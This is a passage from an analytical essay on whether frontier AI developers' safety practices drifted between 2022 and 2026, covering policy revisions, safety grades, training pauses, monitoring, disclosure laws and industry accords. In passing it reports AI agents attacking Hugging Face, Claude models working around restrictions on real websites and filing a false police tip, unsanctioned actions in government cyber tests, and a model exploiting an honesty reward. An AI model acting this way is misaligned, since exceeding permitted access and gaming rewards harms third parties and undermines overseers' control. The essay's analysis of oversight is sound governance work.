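| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No grade in the table fell, which counts against the claim that every aspect of safety is deteriorating. The improvement may be partly due to changes in measurement, because the institute revised its indicators between editions. The panel can also grade only what it can see, so a company could raise its grade by describing its existing safeguards more fully.

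The grades also measure a company's practices, not its safety margin. That margin can shrink as the company's models become more capable, even while its grade rises. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside groups that tested one company's models, covering biology, hacking, deception and sabotage. More specialists were examining models than in 2022, but the longest continuous access any of the nine groups had was only between two and three weeks.

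### Safety staff and what they report

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that the team never received that share. Both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who had left that February, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date.

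OpenAI's broken promise of computing power is stronger evidence of drift than the resignations because the company had promised a specific amount. But if the computing power never arrived, OpenAI failed to carry out a commitment, which is different from drifting away from an earlier, better practice.

In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the head of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk had stepped down. OpenAI replied that another executive had already been running its safety advisory group for two months, so the function continued. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". That fits structural secrecy well, because staff who do not know what their company promised cannot notice when it does less than that.

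Barkett and colleagues suggest placing such accounts on one timeline with policy changes and competitive events, and cite further departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026. If people who left at different times independently described the same erosion, their accounts together would be better evidence than any single one. But the timeline would omit people who stayed because they were satisfied.

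The number of reported departures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many safety staff a developer has. A safety team of 20 that loses 3 people in a year has lost 15 per cent of its staff. If the team grows to 100 and loses 10, the number of departures for newspapers to report has more than tripled, but the rate has fallen to 10 per cent. No leading developer appears to publish a yearly count of its safety staff, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. The available testimony supports the claim that commercial deadlines squeezed safety work at OpenAI in 2024, but it cannot show a trend across the industry up to 2026.

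### Policy revisions that had little to do with rivals

Rasmussen's effort gradient can operate without competitors, so revisions that reduced work for a company's own staff deserve as much attention as exceptions made because of rivals. Anthropic keeps the best public record of such revisions. In March 2025, for example, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, because it thought the commitment added unnecessary complexity.

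On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard that protects its more dangerous models from theft. The standard had covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the standard mainly addressed weapons misuse by large numbers of people, who were more likely to get past a model's filters than to obtain a stolen copy. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

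The argument is plausible, but the change came only eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Had Anthropic kept the old wording, it might have had to build more protection before the release or breach its policy. It cited neither a rival's release nor a new safety finding in its explanation. Internal records could show whether staff raised the question because of the threat or because of the launch.

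Anthropic still addresses insiders in its current recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, it recommends that developers be protected even against malicious employees with the highest access and against their own chief executive. These recommendations apply to a higher level of capability than the 2025 standard, so they are compatible with it.

The July 2026 revision reduced scrutiny of Anthropic's reasoning inside the company. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Four and a half months later, it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with everyone else receiving a version with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Restricting access does protect secrets, and a company that worries about insiders has reason to do it, but it also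 means that fewer people can notice a bad argument, which is how structural secrecy starts. The revision also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version, which slightly helps outside readers.

Some dangers have been removed from the frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, along with references to hacking, which had only ever been under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic added sabotage by AI systems in the same rewrite, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

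OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it stopped treating persuasion and mass manipulation as a critical risk in its framework. Research does not seem to have prompted the change, since Fortune pointed to studies that had found chatbots highly persuasive. Although persuasiveness is not necessarily dangerous and OpenAI could still restrict its use through its rules for users, a company learning from evidence would normally explain why more persuasive models needed less testing.

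### Safeguards and checks added since 2022

At the end of 2022, no developer had a published framework for catastrophic risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that, of the 12 frameworks in place by December 2025, 11 cover protecting the model from theft, 9 set capability thresholds, and 8 contain conditions for halting development. Companies could drift from these standards only after adopting them, so complaints about weakened frameworks refer to standards introduced after 2022.

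The frameworks have also produced working safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection it planned to build before its models became much more useful to people making weapons: access controls, filters that block dangerous requests in real time, slower monitoring, and a rapid response when someone finds a way past the filters. It activated protections of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out from its tests that the model had crossed this threshold. Two months later OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution.

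After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI added other safeguards besides isolation and monitoring. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes encrypting saved versions of the model and running alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. The tests address Hobbhahn's complaint that companies test too late. OpenAI also found Astra considerably harder to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

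In 2026 companies held back or restricted several models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes how Anthropic gave the public a protected version of Claude and only trusted organisations a version without the usual safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August to improve its security. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 in September. These decisions cost money and are hard to reconcile with a simple story of decline. However, some restrictions were not voluntary, since the American government ordered those placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and was responsible for the limited release of GPT-5.6.

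Outside testers have also gained access that none of them had in 2022. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot covered one month and was voluntary, but it let an outside body see the hazardous work before release at four competitors in the same period.

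### Warnings in October and November 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One action, a false tip to a police website, had gone undetected and unreported for two months.

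In a second disclosure that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs (21 per cent) that the UK institute carried out. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model's hacking safeguards were off.

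These disclosures show that containment was inadequate at a developer and at a government tester, but not that it had become worse. Nobody has an equivalent rate for 2024, and an older model in the same tests might have done nothing harmful only because it lacked the skill. The institute's open internet connection may have been safe enough for earlier models, in which case the boundary of safe operation moved while practice stayed the same. Repeating the 43 runs with older models under the same conditions would be a useful next step.

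On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

Fears reported anonymously cannot show how strong a safeguard is, and Axios did not say what share of staff held them. They are still relevant to the theory of drift because, in Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch were not alarmed. If Axios is right, the boundary that many staff perceive has not moved or has moved inward, and the companies' problem is closer to the one in race theory. Executives may see the risks differently, and Axios reported less about their views.

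### Ten changes and what came before them

The table below applies the test from Barkett and colleagues to ten changes. "Looser" means that the company had more freedom or less scrutiny after the change.

| Date | Change | What came before | Direction | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI fits GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into a week | Leaders set a launch date, one day before Google's developer conference | Looser | Competition |
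| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three | Safety finding: frequent tests were rushed | Looser | Learning, if later tests improved |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival's are weaker | New models from DeepSeek, xAI and Google | Looser | Competition |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Neither; its own launch was eight days away | Looser | Unclear |
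| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates stronger protections | Safety finding: tests could not rule out a dangerous ability | Stricter | Learning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | Fear of careless rivals, and ambiguous test results | Looser | Both |
| July 2026 | Anthropic limits who sees full risk reports | Neither; the company was growing | Looser | Unclear |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI adds isolation and monitoring | Safety finding: the attack on Hugging Face | Stricter | Learning |
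| September 2026 | Anthropic leaves the UK institute out of tests of Mythos 5.1 | The institute's report on Mythos 5, and limits on access outside the United States | Looser | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Anthropic cuts internet access in its internal evaluations | Safety finding: unintended actions on real websites | Stricter | Learning |

All three stricter changes followed a safety finding. Of the seven looser ones, two fit competition as an explanation, one fits learning, one fits both, and three fit neither. A different choice of ten changes could give different totals, and Anthropic looks more changeable than rivals that explain less because its record is well documented. Barkett and colleagues would need the whole set of revisions, coded by people who did not know which events preceded each one.

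The three unclear cases show a gap in the test. It detects only responses to rivals, but drift in Rasmussen's sense needs no competitive event, so the test will miss some of it. The insider exclusion and the limit on risk reports are small, locally sensible decisions that slightly reduce protection, so they resemble the drift he described more closely than the openly argued rewrite of February 2026 does.

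### A different answer for each indicator

Shrinking testing time is the best evidence of drift. People inside and outside the companies have described it since 2024, and release schedules explain it. Harder tests also need more time. The evidence is still incomplete, and METR's growing access to OpenAI's models in 2025 shows that the decline was not uniform.

Disclosure has improved since 2022, with a setback in 2025. Companies now report more about internal models and their own failures than anyone required of them four years ago, although full access within Anthropic has narrowed. The index grades also indicate improvement, but they add little independent support because they largely measure the same disclosures.

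Safeguards against misuse are stronger than in 2022, when most of them did not exist. Containment during tests has repeatedly failed, and companies have tightened it after each major failure. The models have also improved, and no published measurement compares their improvement with that of the safeguards, so it is unclear whether the safety margin has grown. The public evidence on staffing is too limited to support a conclusion.

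Developers have added reporting duties to their policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also given themselves more discretion over what they must do before proceeding. Filters, monitors and reports mostly require money and labour, which the leading companies can increasingly afford. Longer tests and fixed triggers for stopping slow these companies relative to their rivals, and these precautions have weakened most.

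## Counter-pressure inside AI companies

Longer tests and fixed stopping points cost a company time, so they last only if people inside the company keep defending them. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign could hold practice away from the boundary only while someone kept it up, because the pressure of cost is always present. His remark suggests three questions about any measure a company adopts against drift:

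1. Does it act all the time, or only after a scare?
2. Does it rest with people who are not responsible for the release schedule?
3. Does it grow as commercial pressure grows?

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

After losing Challenger in 1986, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the booster joints whose seals had failed, and set up a safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. In 2003 it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff at NASA's field centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. In the decade before the accident, NASA had also cut the shuttle workforce by more than 40 per cent and required fewer inspections by its own staff. Its leaders had set a February 2004 deadline for finishing the main American part of the International Space Station, and managers received a screensaver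 that counted down to it.

The redesigned joints worked until the shuttles retired in 2011. They were part of the rocket, so nobody had to argue for them again before each launch. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the safety work that people did have to argue for. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

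### Who can stop a training run

Anthropic gives much of this power to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its July 2026 policy, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and oversees whether safety work has enough resources. The job exists whether or not anything has gone wrong recently, but the officer's independence is limited. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the release schedule, shares the final decision, and the policy names nobody to settle a disagreement between them. The board usually learns of their decision afterwards.

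At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic stopped or reversed work twice in early 2026, before its models' first publicly reported break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had started leaving notes for a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

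The second stop, in April, concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns to repeat behaviour that scores well. Engineers were producing practice tasks faster than reviewers could check them and deal with the faults. In some runs, the company had also accidentally trained the model on its written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide how it actually reasons. Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for faults such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated them only after repair.

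A developer can therefore stop work without a public scare, though Anthropic did so only after production had outgrown review. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. The effort gradient would produce such dismissals, although the reviewers may have misjudged some difficult cases. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

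### Reports, complaints and public goals

Drift is easier to notice when a company has recorded its original practice. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy departures. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A lapsed safeguard should therefore appear in the next report, within six months. This works only if staff notice the lapse, and Williams and Freund point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting by companies.

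The employees who read the unredacted reports provide some protection, because they can object if the public version is misleading. Internal comments also go to the chief executive, the safety officer and the board. But the policy guarantees only 200 readers, which would be 10 per cent of a company of 2,000 people and 4 per cent of one of 5,000, so this check weakens as the company grows unless Anthropic chooses to widen it.

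Anthropic staff who suspect a breach of the company's safety policy can choose who receives their report. At least one recipient is an executive who does not report to the safety officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. In early 2026, Anthropic added a way to ask informally about possible violations. These channels are less useful to an employee who thinks a decision is reckless but permitted, and the policy now permits a great deal. That employee can speak publicly, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

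Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and grades its own progress on them. It hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" for work that may conflict with commercial priorities, and says it will try not to lower goals just because it missed them. By April 2026 it had met two goals, which were to launch several ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are easy to verify, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making its models safer. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

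### Staff and computing power set aside for safety

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July of that year. The team reportedly never received its share, and OpenAI broke it up within a year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 per cent of the total falls to 2.2 per cent after two years and 0.7 per cent after three.

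The figure for OpenAI's 2026 monitoring is also about 20 per cent, but it is a share of the computing power used by the monitored work, so the total rises as the company runs more agents. Heath (2026) calls this "a substantial compute tax". OpenAI requires the monitoring for the work it covers, whereas managers could make the Superalignment team wait for computing power while other research continued. As monitoring uses more computing power, managers also have more reason to reduce it, for example by narrowing the list of activities that need monitoring.

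Staff transfers can end more quietly. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Criteria are better than an end date because a team cannot leave simply when time runs out. But evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, received too little attention during the campaign. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations.

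### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's pause was really several stops with different lengths and conditions. The table draws on the company's posts of 18 August and 26 August.

| What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored a limited route, then reviewed the rest one by one | Each run had to be safe under new controls |
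| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | No separate test published; OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and widen monitoring |
| Work on Astra and on hacking that fell short of new security standards | Much of it was still paused on 18 August | A move to more secure environments, with safety research first in line |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 26 August | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended |

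OpenAI has given two accounts of why it paused training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to its tests of Astra (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August it had announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to the notice, a model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

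The test result matters for the first question because, since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra as the framework required. A rule that OpenAI had written 16 months earlier, under less immediate pressure, therefore contributed to the pause. The breach had happened only weeks before, so it is impossible to tell how firmly the company would have applied the rule if the breach had not occurred.

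OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, at first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race. The run on hold may have been for a later model, so the release does not prove that OpenAI cut the safety work short. But the company's own leaders judged whether its safeguards were adequate, and the published conditions included no figure that an outsider could check.

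Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its July disclosures. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to Amodei's essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described a delay to training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a model's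 release.

The confusion probably arose because the essay also describes other delays. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) was therefore right about a pause in releases, but the six weeks refer to pretraining.

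Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided its next models needed better security and alignment than it then had. If so, the delay does better on the first question than OpenAI's pause, though it followed incidents in the summer and public criticism in November. It does less well on the second question. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January, but it has not published the standard it will apply, and the people who decide also run the business. The timing is encouraging on the third question, because the delay came in the same month as the company's stock market listing.

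One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would use the six weeks to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would blow the whistle if the delay were only a cover for racing ahead. Another reader commented separately that the company was taking other expensive steps, such as moving researchers to safety work. The transfers suggest a real change, but they do not show whether Anthropic had already planned to spend the six weeks refining models. Records of how it had planned to use its computers in November and December would show this, and outside evaluators who now work inside the company could ask to see them.

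How much a delay helps depends on what staff do with the time. In the earlier example, a company's 10-unit margin lasts 8.3 months under a net pressure of 0.2 units a month and a boundary that advances 1 unit a month. Stopping the boundary's advance for six weeks extends this to about 9.6 months, or to about 11.3 months if staff also use the time to add 2 units of lasting protection. A permanent measure that slows the loss of margin by 0.3 units a month, with no delay, extends it to 11.1 months.

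Some of Anthropic's work could be lasting in this sense. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Nolan adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved "indefinitely" to safety and security work before Anthropic began moving another 100 or more.

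Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a much more powerful model can help build its successor, and this wait could also become permanent. It would take up 23 per cent of the interval between such models if they arrived every 60 days, and 47 per cent if they arrived every 30 days. Because the wait would slow development proportionally more as models arrived faster, managers would have more reason to shorten it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

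### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, employees of competing developers tried to create pressure that no single company could create alone. In an open letter, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter said that the world lacked such tools, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz stresses that it did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. It had 1,224 signatures when he wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

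In Rasmussen's terms, people at the staff level had bypassed company management to address government. Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it down.

The letter was only partly a staff initiative. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives much of the credit to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders signed. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, and alarm at that news may explain much of its support. The signatories did not commit to refusing work on any particular run, but they have skills that their employers would struggle to replace, and executives now know that many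 of them would support a coordinated slowdown.

### Which measures are likely to last

| Measure | Acts all the time? | Rests with people outside the release schedule? | Grows with commercial pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety officer | Yes | Partly; the chief executive shares the decision | Not automatically |
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | Yes, for models that may have reached that level | No; company leaders judge the safeguards | Only if pressure brings more such models |
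| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months | Partly; at least 200 employees read them in full | No; the minimum number of readers is fixed |
| Anthropic's reporting channels | Yes | Partly; staff can choose the recipient | Not automatically |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power | It should have | No; company leaders controlled the supply | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Yes | Partly; safety, security and research teams all receive the most urgent alerts | Yes, as more agents run |
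| Anthropic's public roadmap | Yes | No; Anthropic sets and grades the goals | Only if Anthropic raises them |
| The 2026 training pauses | No | No | Too few cases to tell |
| The employees' letter | No | Partly; many signatories build the models | Possibly |

Monitoring and isolated computing clusters have the best chance of outlasting the events of 2026. They are part of the equipment, like NASA's redesigned joints, so someone would have to decide to remove them. But people still have to respond to the alerts, and Anthropic's reviewers have already shown how that response can weaken.

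Regular publication can also make the caution that follows an incident last longer. After its summer incidents, Anthropic began setting up a process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Outsiders would see if a report was missed, but not if a reassigned engineer drifted back to product work. The transfers of November 2026 are therefore more likely to be gradually undone than the reporting, even though Anthropic calls the earlier transfers indefinite. A yearly count of safety staff as a share of all technical staff would show whether staff were moving back.

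The Columbia accident investigators could recommend that NASA headquarters fund safety work directly, because headquarters sat above the shuttle programme. At a frontier developer, the chief executive is ultimately responsible for the release schedule, so only the board, someone outside the company or, in Anthropic's case, its trust can provide the same independence.

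## Counter-pressure from law, markets and agreements between companies

A company that adopts a safeguard alone pays for the work and also loses customers to a faster rival. Suppose two developers each earn 100 a year, and a month of extra testing costs 3. If only one of them tests, it loses another 8 to its rival, so it ends up with 89 and the rival with 108. If a law makes both of them test, each earns 97, so the safeguard costs a company 3 instead of the 11 it would lose by testing alone.

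In Rasmussen's diagram, a company that shows restraint alone moves toward economic failure. A rule that binds all its rivals removes the part of the cost gradient that comes from competition, but the testing still costs 3, and engineers will still look for easier ways to do it. The rule also helps less if it leaves out a rival. If a third developer outside the law took 4 from each of the other two, each would be left with 93.

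### Disclosure and incident-reporting laws

Disclosure laws counter drift indirectly, because a developer that has to publish its safety framework and report its accidents risks embarrassment, lawsuits and stricter laws if its safety practices slip. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that New York adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of New York's law had covered only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

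California's SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of the law's first year. The law's author, Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines four categories of incident. Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control, require a death or an injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A break-in that injured nobody does not easily fit any of them.

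| Law | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closer to covering an attack like the one in July. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's own duties are binding. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have them. Regulators will therefore learn mostly from accidents, even though near misses could show them earlier where the boundary of safe operation lies.

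Penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

California has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One state law creates government-approved auditors and another will make auditors register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. In September the governor ordered officials to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown. The recommendations were due on 16 November, two days before the governor announced the state's next steps. New state laws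 usually take effect the following January, and Moses expects the federal Justice Department to resist binding ones.

### Government access before release

A June 2026 White House executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order barred mandatory licensing, and its final version shortened the review window to 30 days, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

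Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

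Officials believed that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that by then the department had also shut out security specialists in allied countries.

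The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. If so, it was a strong counter-gradient. But a company can keep away from a boundary only if it knows where the boundary is. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

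Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. The export controls still showed that an outside body can stop the use of a frontier model within hours.

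### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
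3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Capability thresholds would block training or deployment that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

The government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. The evaluators could see tests and internal use that a review before release would miss, and they would be present between incidents.

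These proposals have been outlined but not yet written into a bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December and a framework on the pace of development a month later.

The waiting period would slow progress less than its length suggests, because companies can keep using older models for research. Lifland estimates that applying a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, and Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would delay them by only two or three days. These estimates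 are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The rule would also need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities", since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

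Blocking a model requires someone to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and Lifland expects such judgements to remain contested. He still prefers government decisions to companies weighing their own risks, but he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than assess a safety argument, though companies might disguise how they use it.

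### Agreements between rivals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

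The last two layers would give some authority to people who don't work to the release schedule. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding", so a signatory that delayed its external audit would face criticism at most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success for voluntary responsibility.

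An agreement to slow development would do more to weaken the cost gradient, but it would raise an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Parekh recounts that when Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is not in itself a conspiracy, but customers can argue that companies that slow down together deprive them of better products.

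The dispute is partly about whether safety can justify such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, which is close to Rasmussen's argument about the cost gradient. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could reply that a shared safety test is much narrower than a ban on price competition. Their legal position would be stronger if a law required the delay, since each company would then be obeying the government rather than its rivals.

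### Liability and insurance

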